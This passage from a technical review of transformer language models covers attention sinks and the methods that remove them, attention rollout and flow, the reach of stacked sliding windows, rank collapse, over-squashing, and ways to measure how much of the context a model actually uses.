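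In Llama 3 8B, the sink rate was 99 per cent on natural text and 91 per cent on random tokens. It fell to 0 on text that repeated a single token, because every position had the same internal vector as the first and the sink dispersed among them. The first token's residual-stream vector had a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but its keys and values had much smaller norms. It still received high attention scores because the queries pointed in nearly the same direction as its key.

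Gu and colleagues then gave each head an extra learnable key whose value vector was fixed at zero. With this change, 73 per cent of heads had a sink on the extra key, none had one on the first token, and the prediction loss was almost unchanged (3.72 instead of 3.73). At least in this small model, a position that adds nothing to a head's output can replace the first token as the sink. When they fixed the extra value vector at a large length instead, the sink returned to the first token.

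They also removed the requirement that weights sum to 1, by passing each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The sink rate fell from 18 per cent to below 1. When the sigmoid weights were rescaled to sum to 1, it was 30 per cent. The result held at 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 2.5 per cent with unnormalised sigmoid weights and 45 per cent with softmax. The unnormalised version had a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

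Normalisation is therefore a major cause of sinks in these models, but sinks may also have other causes. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink that strengthens with depth in Mamba, a recurrent design without softmax attention. The paper measures this sink using a "hidden attention" matrix derived from the model's recurrences and an adapted version of the sink rate, so its percentages may not be comparable with those for transformers.

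### Sinks as a limit on mixing

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing. Repeated averaging across layers can make the vectors at different positions too similar, an effect related to rank collapse. A head that attends to the start token limits this by leaving the other vectors nearly unchanged.

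A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B illustrates this. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head does almost nothing when it attends to the start token. Entropy is low in both cases, so it doesn't separate them. Distance does, but it is misleading because it is 1 when the head is active and large when the head is almost inactive.

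To test how attention sinks affect mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change spread much more when they removed the start token, and the attention maps became smoother. But removing a token that the model has always seen may disrupt more than mixing. In a 120-million-parameter model that they trained with a fixed start token, removing the token reduced the sink rate from 91 per cent to almost 0 and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The effects of a changed word might spread differently in any model that has stopped working, whatever the cause.

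Barbero and colleagues avoid this problem in their training experiments, which varied the length of the training texts while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although all the models had similar losses. Over-mixing would explain this, but so would the simpler no-op account. Longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens, which together collect more weight, so an idle head needs a stronger sink to outweigh them.

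Barbero and colleagues also compared the Llama 3.1 models, using a stricter threshold of 0.8, and found sink rates of 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion one and 78 per cent in the 405-billion one. Gu and colleagues found that sinks grew with size in only one of the five model families they examined. The threshold may explain much of the disagreement, because at 0.3 Llama 3 8B already scores 99 per cent, which leaves larger models almost no room to score higher. The figures imply that the first token gets at least 63 per cent of all attention weight in the 405-billion-parameter model, so an uncorrected average over its heads mainly reflects attention to that token.

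In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trace sinks to "massive activations", which are extremely large entries in the start token's vector. In six models, this vector became thousands of times longer at about the depth where the sinks appeared. They then removed the feed-forward network's output for the start token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The start token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the sink rate, normally 85 to 100 per cent, was 0 throughout. This is good evidence that massive activations cause the sinks in that model.

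They connect the same activations to a "compression" of the middle layers. They measure compression with another entropy, computed from the singular values of the matrix of all token vectors. These values describe how the matrix's total squared length is divided among independent directions. This entropy dropped to 0.02 bits in the intact Llama model but stayed near 0.5 bits after the intervention. A single very long vector can produce a low value. If the start token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, at least 99.9 per cent of the squared length lies along one direction, however varied those 999 vectors are. The low value is therefore weak evidence that the model has compressed its representation of the rest of the text.

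Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three stages: broad mixing in roughly the first fifth of the layers, little mixing until about 85 per cent of the depth, and then more local attention. They measure mixing by the average entropy of the attention rows, which starts high and falls sharply when the sinks appear. As with BERT's separators, a rising $s$ can cause this fall even if $H'$ stays the same. If the sink adds nothing, it is right to count its weight here, because the head does mix less. But the fall does not show whether the head also became more selective among the other tokens.

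### Models with another way to do nothing

If sinks serve to switch heads off, giving heads another way to switch off should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by gate values between 0 and 1, computed from the vector at the query's position. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent. The gated models also predicted text better. In one comparison, gating lowered a 15-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

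A change of this size would greatly increase entropy even if heads divided their remaining attention among the other tokens in the same proportions as before. For a row with $H' = 3$ nats, reducing $s$ from 0.467 to 0.048 raises the entropy from 2.29 to 3.05 nats, or from about 10 to 21 effective positions. However, not every row becomes broader, because Qiu and colleagues found that gating strengthened the model's tendency to attend to individual tokens in the last layer.

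With gating, the attention map also no longer shows whether a head is active. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the sink indicates that a head is adding little. In a gated model, a head may attend evenly to the whole text, and its gate may then multiply the result by nearly 0. The head's entropy would be at the maximum while its output was negligible, so entropy and distance need to be read together with the gate values.

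Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, change the weights themselves. They replace each softmax weight $a_{ij}$ with

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \alpha_i\, a_{ij} + \frac{\bar\alpha - \alpha_i}{N},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the input, $\bar\alpha$ is its running average during training and $N$ is the number of keys. They trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to imitate larger ones. The first token received less weight than under standard softmax, and attention entropy was the highest of the three methods compared in most layers of the largest model. That model also averaged 62.4 per cent on six reasoning and question-answering tests, against 60.8 for standard attention.

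Part of the rise in entropy follows from the formula. When $\alpha_i$ is below its average $\bar\alpha$, the second term adds the same amount to every position, which makes the row more even regardless of what the model has learned. When $\alpha_i$ is above average, the second term is negative and can push small weights below 0, where Shannon's formula no longer applies. For a query that sees all $N$ positions, the new weights sum to $\bar\alpha$ whatever the value of $\alpha_i$, so the head cannot turn off as a gated head can. At $\alpha_i = 0$ it averages the whole text, so its entropy is highest when it is least selective.

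The third method in their comparison, which OpenAI used in its GPT-OSS models, adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator so that the weights can sum to less than 1. It reduced the first token's weight but left much of it in place. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) likewise reports that, in a trial of this method, the constant took most of the sink's weight in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

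This differs from Gu and colleagues' extra key, which replaced the first-token sink entirely. A likely reason is that a key's score depends on the query, whereas the constant is the same for every query. A head like the one for apostrophes has to be idle for some tokens and active for others, and the first token's key still lets it distinguish between them.

### Whether sinks are inert

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations of the sink in the literature, either as a null position for heads with nothing to attend to or as a place where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* likewise cites an analysis in which the sink encodes structured, global information that affects the generated text.

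When the sink is a fixed start token in a causal model, it cannot store information about the current text, which limits the storage reading. The token attends only to itself, so its vectors in each layer are the same for every text. It can still supply a constant, which may be useful. Sinks at later positions, in image patches or in bidirectional models such as BERT do not have this restriction.

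A sink whose content never changes could still convey information through its attention weight. If a head adds $s$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, later layers could use the result to determine how strongly the head attended to other tokens.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the constant part is not small. The study took 128 feed-forward neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. It divided each neuron's activation among the input tokens by multiplying each token's initial vector by the gradient of the activation. In the later layers, most of the activation went to the start token. The method blocks gradients through queries and keys, so this share must come through the content that heads transfer, not through the start token's effect on the attention weights. This is hard to reconcile with a sink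 that adds nothing.

The start token's short value vectors can add up to a large effect if many heads write them in similar directions over many layers. But even if they account for a large share of a neuron's activation, they may explain little about why the neuron responds to one text and not another, because they are identical in both. Setting them to zero while keeping all attention weights fixed would show how much the model depends on them.

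In the later layers, most of the attribution goes to the start token. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is linked to attention sinks, and they exclude the start token from their other analyses. With it excluded, they found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, and that more distant tokens matter increasingly after that. In the later layers, this finding applies only to the minority of the attribution that remains.

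## How information spreads across layers

One layer's attention map cannot show how much of the input a position draws on, because heads after the first layer take as input vectors that already combine several tokens. In a text of 1,002 tokens, for example, token 1,001 might act as a summary. In layer 1, it attends evenly to the 1,000 tokens before it. In layer 2, the last token attends only to the summary token, so its attention row has an entropy of 0 and a distance of 1, the same as in a head that copies the previous token. Yet the vector it receives can contain information from all of the first 1,000 tokens.

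The broad step is visible in the summary token's row in layer 1, which has an entropy of 6.91 nats and an attention distance of 500.5 tokens. But this is one of 1,002 rows, so if every other token attended only to itself, the layer's average distance would be 0.5 tokens.

A single attention map can also make integration look wider than it is. Suppose that in layer 1 every position copies the same feature from token 1, and that a head in layer 2 transfers only that feature. The head could attend evenly to 1,000 positions, with an entropy of 6.91 nats, and still receive information from just one token.

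### How far stacked windows can reach

In a network whose heads all use a sliding window, the number of layers sets a hard limit on how far information can travel. With a window of $W$ tokens, including the query's own, a head can read at most $W-1$ places back. Let $R_l$ be the greatest distance back at which a token can affect a position's vector after $l$ layers. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token, so $R_0 = 0$. In the next layer, the farthest visible position is $W-1$ places back, and its vector can depend on tokens a further $R_l$ places back. Therefore

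$$R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1).$$

DeLise and Cromelin (2026) give this derivation in *Thinking Outside the Box*, and *LT2* (2026) proves the same limit by induction for networks that apply one layer repeatedly. For 28 layers and a window of 1,024 tokens, the limit is 28,644 tokens. Other attention patterns need fewer layers. *LT2* notes that reach grows exponentially with depth in PowerAttention, which adds heads that look 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, information can travel 1,000 places in six layers even without a local window.

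Reach identifies the tokens that could affect a position but doesn't measure how much they do. Suppose that in each of the 28 layers, every position keeps half of its vector and replaces the other half with an even average over its window. The farthest token then has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-93}$. The weighted average distance is 7,161 tokens, and the farther half of the 28,644-token reach contributes less than a thousandth of the weight.

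In this example the average distance grows in proportion to depth, because every step in a causal model goes backwards. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) reports slower growth for image models built from linear attention, a variant without softmax that needs less compute. It assumes that each layer spreads information symmetrically in both directions, so the steps partly cancel and the typical distance grows only with the square root of depth. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites measurements and theory indicating that the effective range of sliding-window attention also grows more slowly than depth, with more weight on recent tokens.

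DeLise and Cromelin tested whether language models pass information along such indirect routes. They fed in prompts one token at a time and stored keys and values for only the latest 512 tokens, without recomputing them as the window moved. Each prompt began with a secret code, continued with filler and ended by asking for the code. The model chose among four candidates, so chance accuracy was 25 per cent. All five models were always right when the last token could attend to the code directly. When the code was one place further back, the last token could get it only from positions that had attended to it earlier. Accuracy was then 32 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47 for Qwen2.5-3B, 82 for Llama 3.1 8B, 97 for Mistral 7B and 100 for Muse Glimmer 30B.

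The question takes up roughly the last ten tokens, so in that test its first tokens could still attend to the code directly and pass it to later ones. In a second version, DeLise and Cromelin moved the code far enough back that almost none of the question could attend to it directly. Muse Glimmer still scored 96 per cent and Mistral 89, while Llama scored 56 and the Qwen models were near chance. In the two best models, filler tokens had probably picked up the code before the question. Both models have sliding windows in their published designs, which may have trained them to relay information, but two models are too few to establish that. The test also went only about ten tokens past the first 512, whereas Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, could in principle relay information over 16,352 tokens with this window.

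### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace a position's attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer to get one map $M^{(l)}$. To represent the residual connection, they mix this map in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position attends only to itself. Attention rollout then multiplies the results across layers:

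$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 M^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

Multiplying the layers' attention matrices is the same as following every route from a position down to an input token, multiplying the weights along each route, and adding up the products. Each row of the result sums to 1.

Consider a causal model with three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, position 2 has the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0) and position 3 has (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Mixing with the identity changes them to (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In layer 2, position 3 has the weights (0, 0.8, 0.2), which become (0, 0.4, 0.6). The rollout for position 3 is then

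$$0.4 \times (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 \times (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.22, 0.30, 0.48).$$

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a token's score is the largest total flow that can pass between it and the position. For token 1, the route through position 2 carries 0.4 and the route through position 3 carries 0.1, so the score is 0.5. The method computes each token's score separately, and the scores need not sum to 1.

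| Input token | Weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Position 3 gives token 1 no attention weight in layer 2, but both methods show an indirect connection between them. The entropy rises from 0.50 nats for the layer-2 row to 1.05 nats for the rollout.

To validate rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer without a causal mask to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They measured each input word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 examples, importance had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. When they measured importance by gradients instead,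 the correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

The first layer's raw weights did almost as well as rollout; their correlations were 0.69 and 0.53. The first layer alone therefore gave most of rollout's advantage over the last layer, at least on this task. The methods also did poorly on a second model, a DistilBERT fine-tuned to judge sentiment. Over 100 sentences, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

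Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in causal models, because the first token attends only to itself and so keeps any weight that reaches it. Attention sinks make this much worse. In GPT-2 small, the first token receives 57 per cent of attention on average. If every layer gave it that share, rollout over 12 layers would assign it 98 per cent of the total, however little content it supplied. Correcting for the number of visible tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema suggest, would not remove the effect of a sink.

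Rollout did badly when *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to models that generate text. On a question-answering set, its mean average precision at picking out the relevant words was 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method, which manipulates attention to a token and observes how the prediction changes. *AtMan* left out attention flow because it needs too much computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text multiplies it by 16.

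### What rollout leaves out

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derive an exact formula that shows what is missing from rollout. For a network with attention and residual connections but no MLPs, the final vectors are, apart from a constant,

$$X^{(L)} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \left(P_{h_L} \cdots P_{h_1}\right) X \left(W_{h_1} \cdots W_{h_L}\right).$$

In each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. The matrices $P$ are the attention maps of the heads on the path, and the matrices $W$ combine their value and output matrices. Rollout keeps the products of attention maps but drops the products of $W$, which determine what information each path carries. For example, rollout counts a connection between a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2 even if the second head does not read from the directions the first one writes to.

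Paths can also cancel. If two paths from a token each have a weight of 0.3 and deliver opposite vectors, the token contributes nothing, but rollout gives it 0.6. Rollout cannot represent the cancellation because all its entries are positive or zero.

The assumption of an equal split between attention and the residual connection also matters more with depth. If each of 12 layers keeps half of a position's vector and takes the rest from attention, the direct route from the position's own token has a final weight of 0.0002. If each layer keeps 90 per cent, the weight is 0.28. The vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT suggest that the retained part can be much larger than the rest.

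Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found that rollout also loses the differences between positions, assigning practically the same sources to every position in deeper models. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They compared the rows of each rollout using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if two rows have no overlap. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, although the models predicted age about equally well.

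The equal split largely accounts for this. If all positions attended in the same way, mixing each map with the identity would halve the coefficient in every layer, giving 0.125, 0.00049 and 0.00000095 at those depths, close to the measured values. A broad, uniform rollout in a deep network is therefore weak evidence that the network has mixed its input to that extent.

The shared row still depended somewhat on training, since it differed more from an even spread in trained models than in untrained ones. Biccari and colleagues ranked the measurements by rollout and by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the prediction. The two rankings shared on average 50 to 78 per cent of their top six entries, depending on depth, but agreed only weakly over all 72 measurements.

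Rollout also gives the same map whichever answer is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. Later methods address some of these gaps. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined attention with gradients, which ties the map to a particular answer, and *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads before rolling them out. GlobEnc (Modarressi and colleagues, 2022) replaces raw attention weights with attributions that include other parts of the encoder layer. These methods cover more of the computation, but each must still be tested against the effects of changing the input.

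### Local heads and distant responses in video transformers

Researchers can avoid rollout's assumptions by altering one token and measuring how the vectors at other positions respond. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, did this in V-JEPA, a video transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. They ranked all 384 heads by attention distance within the image and kept either the half with the shortest distances or the half with the longest. Then they changed the central token's vector by 2 per cent of its length and measured the responses at the 52 patches around the edge of the frame.

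In the early layers, the edge of the frame responded more strongly with the long-distance heads than with the short-distance heads, as their attention distances would suggest. This advantage shrank with depth, and in the deep layers the response was stronger with the short-distance heads. Short steps of attention over successive layers had carried the change across the frame and to other points in time.

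How far each set of heads spreads information is less clear from this comparison, because the long-distance half produced weaker responses overall. A network that amplifies every change will show a larger response at the edge even if it does not spread information further. Dividing the response at the edge by the response near the centre would separate overall amplification from spread.

Yang and colleagues also measured how important each head is for recognising actions. In 3,000 trials, they replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with their averages, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features. A head's importance was the average loss of accuracy over the trials in which it was replaced. Removing the most important quarter together lowered accuracy by 34.3 percentage points, but removing the quarter with the shortest spatial distances lowered it by 43.6. Ranking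 the heads individually therefore did not capture how much the local heads contribute together.

Local heads could matter for reasons other than long-range integration. The classifier received the average of all final token vectors, so the averaging already combined information from the whole video. Features that describe only small regions could therefore be enough for classification, and removing the heads that build them would lower accuracy even if no information had to cross the frame. Depth may also contribute, because short attention distances were most common in the middle layers, where important heads were also frequent. Removing the most local quarter of heads therefore takes more heads from those layers than a random choice would. Removing the same number of heads from every layer would control for this.

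To test whether the local heads' attention weights need to depend on the input, Yang and colleagues replaced the attention maps of the removed heads with fixed kernels. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over videos and over all pairs of positions with the same displacement in space and time. The head then applied these same weights to each video's own value vectors. Fixed kernels recovered 56 per cent of the 43.6-point loss, leaving a loss of about 19 points. They recovered 27 per cent of the loss for the most important quarter of heads and 75 per cent for the quarter with the shortest distances in time. Much of what the local heads do is thus neighbourhood averaging with fixed weights, in which only the value vectors change with the input.

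The MLPs affected which heads mattered. Yang and colleagues removed one head at a time and measured how much the vectors changed just after the attention step and again after the MLP in the same layer. The size of the change correlated only weakly with the head's place in the importance ranking, but the rank correlation was clearly stronger after the MLP (−0.21) than before it (−0.05). A negative value means that removing more important heads caused larger changes. In another experiment, they kept only the less important half of the heads and retrained only the MLPs on the original task, without labels. Accuracy partly recovered, so those heads carried information that the original MLPs had not fully used.

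The study also removed heads from three other models with 384 heads each. Removing the most local quarter of heads hurt action recognition more than removing the most important quarter in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and about equally in VideoMAE. The study measured edge responses and fixed kernels only in V-JEPA. Its action recognition task had ten classes and, by the stated split, 280 test videos. Yang and colleagues note that their interventions do not identify the pathways involved.

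### Rank collapse

If layers do nothing but mix, the vectors at different positions become identical. Dong and colleagues proved this for networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections or MLPs. To measure how different the positions still are, they subtract one shared vector from every position, chosen to leave as little as possible, and take the size $r$ of what remains. When $r = 0$, all positions hold the same vector and the matrix of vectors has rank 1, hence the name rank collapse. For one head per layer,

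$$r_L \leq \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{(3^L-1)/2} r_0^{\,3^L},$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weight matrices. If the fraction in brackets equals 1 and $r_0 = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and $7 \times 10^{-9}$ after three. Repeated averaging with fixed weights would shrink differences by only a constant factor per layer. Attention is faster because similar vectors produce similar queries and keys, which make the rows of the attention map more alike, and these rows then mix the vectors even more thoroughly.

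Narrow attention does not prevent collapse, which depends on whether different positions attend differently. If every position attends only to token 1, each row of the attention matrix has an entropy of 0, and without a residual connection every position ends up with the same vector.

Residual connections prevent the collapse because they create a path that skips every layer and leaves the original vectors intact. MLPs can slow the collapse, but layer normalisation makes no difference in the proof. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet, the vectors converged rapidly. As they acknowledge, removing the connections gives the MLPs inputs unlike those in training, so the result shows little about the MLPs' normal role.

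Dong and colleagues also argued that transformers rely almost entirely on short paths. They trained small six-layer models to memorise labels, sort eight letters and find the outer points of a set of ten, then computed predictions from randomly chosen paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. But a path that is useless alone may still matter in combination with others. These tasks may also need only one exchange of information, whereas the summary token and the relayed code in DeLise and Cromelin's prompts each need a path through two heads.

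### Over-squashing

Information can also fade when too many routes converge on one position. Researchers who study graph neural networks call this over-squashing, meaning that a node's final vector becomes insensitive to another node's initial vector. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) applies the idea to causal transformers, where early tokens have more routes to the last position than late tokens do.

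In a text of five tokens and two layers, for example, token 1 can reach position 5 through any of the five intermediate positions, but token 5 can reach it only through its own. If every position attends evenly to all visible tokens and there is no residual connection, the first token gets 46 per cent of the weight at position 5 and the last gets 4 per cent. The combined weights are far from even, although both layers have the highest possible entropy at every position. Adding a residual connection with rollout's equal split raises the last token's share to 36 per cent, so the connection mainly benefits a position's own token.

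Barbero and colleagues also prove that the final vectors of two different texts can get arbitrarily close as the texts grow. This happens when one text is the other with its last token repeated and position information fades with distance. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the two vectors become identical at some length. A head that attends evenly to 599 ones and a single zero outputs 599/600, which bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds to exactly 1.

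They illustrated the problem with Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in zero, the model began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when asked for the first digit of a zero followed by ones, which fits the advantage of early tokens. It also did much better on the last digit when the prompt hinted that the digit might not be a one. A hint could not have restored a zero that rounding had erased, so at least some of these failures must have another cause, such as where the model attends by default.

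### What local attention can compute

Attention windows limit which sets of strings a transformer can recognise, as well as how far back its heads can see. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, worked out which sets a transformer can recognise when its heads see all earlier tokens, only the previous $k$ tokens, or a mixture of the two. Their model uses fixed-precision numbers and has no position information, and a position cannot attend to itself. The table gives some of their examples, with windows of one token for the local heads.

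| Strings to recognise | Local heads only | Global heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in *a* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starting with *a* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Containing *a* directly followed by *b* | No | No | Yes |
| Balanced brackets, at most two deep | No | No | No |

A network with only local heads can depend on at most the last $Lk$ tokens (the reach derived above with $W = k+1$), so the first token of any longer string is out of range. Global heads can detect whether an *a* occurred earlier but not whether it came last, because nothing in the model marks token order. A local head with a window of one token provides that information.

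Wider windows make the model less expressive in this setting. A head that attends to four earlier tokens cannot distinguish the immediately preceding token from the other three, so for any $k$ above 1 the model recognises strictly fewer sets of strings than with $k = 1$. This comparison allows any number of layers, and replacing one head that attends to $k$ tokens may take up to $k$ layers of heads that attend to one. Suitable position information can remove the difference in expressiveness.

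Li and Cotterell trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Without position information, the results matched the theory. They then trained language models the size of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Compared with using only global heads, making half of the heads local, with a window of one token, lowered perplexity by between 11.5 and 69.7, depending on how the model encoded positions. Li and Cotterell treat this experiment as a sanity check, and larger models with more data might behave differently.

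A head that can attend only to the previous token has an entropy of 0 and a distance of 1 on every text. These are the lowest possible values when the mask allows attention only to earlier tokens. However, adding such heads to global ones lets the network recognise more patterns, including patterns that may occur anywhere in the string.

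## Which parts of the context change the output

Context utilisation is the degree to which a model's output depends on given parts of its input. Researchers measure it by changing those parts or blocking the model's access to them, then comparing the outputs.

The amount of text a model uses can differ from the amount it has access to and the amount the prediction requires. A model given a 50,000-word report has access to every word. Completing "the United States of" requires only the last few words, while completing "as the first chapter showed, the main cause was" requires text from much earlier. The model may still produce a plausible completion without using that chapter.

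A text can also contain information that no practical model could use. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a text that states a hashed password and ends just before the password itself. A hash is easy to compute from a password but infeasible to reverse. In principle the hash narrows the password to very few possibilities, but deleting it would not make a real model's prediction any worse.

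### Measuring the effect of a removal

A common measure is the change in the log-probability of an output when part of the input is missing. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a removed part $R$,

$$\Delta(R) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x_{\setminus R}),$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without $R$. A positive value means that $R$ made the output more probable. A value of 0.69 nats means that it doubled the probability.

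Suppose a long document states in two places that a door code is 4172 and ends by asking for the code. The probabilities below are invented.

| Removed | Probability of "4172" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 0.98 | 0 |
| Second statement | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both | 0.01 | 4.58 |

The probability is also 0.98 with nothing removed. Leave-one-out removal, which deletes one part at a time, therefore gives each statement a score of 0, although together they make the answer 98 times as probable.

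The opposite error occurs when the model needs two statements together. If one sentence gives the code as the year the archive opened and another gives that year, removing either could reduce the probability to 0.01. Each sentence then scores 4.58, and the scores add up to twice the effect of removing both. Averaging over the two orders of removal gives 2.29 per sentence for both duplicate and joint evidence, so the average doesn't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires the full set of combinations, of which there are $2^n$ for $n$ parts.

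Researchers use several kinds of change, which suit different questions.

| Test | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the last *n* tokens remain | How much recent text is enough |
| Shuffling | The order of words in one stretch of text | Whether word order matters there |
| Leave-one-out removal | One sentence, passage or claim disappears | What matters while the rest is present |
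| Moving a fact | The same sentence appears at different places | Whether its position matters |
| Attention knockout | Chosen positions cannot attend to certain others | Which routes the information takes |

### Truncation and shuffling before 2022

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, applied the first two tests to an LSTM, a recurrent network without attention. They compared the network's loss when it read only the most recent tokens with its loss when it read the whole history. With the most recent 150 tokens of newspaper text, or 250 tokens of Wikipedia, its perplexity was within 1 per cent of its value with the whole history.

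Shuffling words within a 20-token stretch had little effect unless the stretch was among the last 20 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing that text with random text from the training set did. The network therefore used information about which words had occurred far back, but not about their order. It needed only about 10 tokens of context to predict determiners such as "the", but more than 200 to predict infrequent words.

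In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that could read 8,192 tokens. Its average perplexity on old books stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of preceding text, although some of its heads attended to tokens more than 5,000 places back. Attention distance would have overstated how far back the text helped the average prediction.

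Distant text helped the model predict some words, although this had little effect on the average. When a word had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, predictions kept improving as the context grew to the full 8,192 tokens. Such words made up about a tenth of the 220,000 tokens tested, so a gain of 0.1 nats on each would lower overall perplexity by only about 1 per cent. In one novel, the model used a chapter heading 2,300 tokens back to number the next chapter. When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" of the new heading rose by more than 10.

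Only the top two layers of the Routing Transformer could select distant tokens by content, while the other 20 used local attention. Its results may not apply to a model with full attention in every layer, which could make more use of distant text.

### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

A model may do worse on shuffled text because it has lost information or because it has never seen text like that. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and treated their measured losses as upper bounds. O'Connor and Andreas separated the two causes by training a new model for each kind of change, so that the changed text was no longer unfamiliar. They defined the share of usable information that a change $f$ removes as

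$$A(f) = \frac{L_f - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of a model with an extra 512 tokens of earlier text, $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss without them, and $L_f$ is the loss with the change applied to them. A value of 0 means the change does not increase the loss, and a value of 1 means the changed text is no more useful than no extra text.

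The experiment used models with the GPT-2 design, trained on Wikipedia, and measured the loss on the tokens after the changed text. The table gives the percentage of usable information removed.

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | For the next 256 tokens | For the 256 after those |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41 | 84 |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14 | 41 |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17 | 14 |
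| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens | 55 | 69 |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39 | 31 |

The substituted text usually had the same topic as the original, so the large loss of usable information shows that distant context supplies more than the topic. For the nearer tokens, deleting every word except nouns removed only 20 per cent of the usable information. For the farther tokens, keeping only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave better predictions than keeping the full text. Deletion cannot add information, and O'Connor and Andreas suggest that it improved predictions by reducing overfitting.

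The 84 per cent figure does not necessarily contradict the LSTM's insensitivity to distant word order. It is a share of a small total, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 per cent. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the loss itself, in which an effect this small would be hard to see. The two networks also differ in design.

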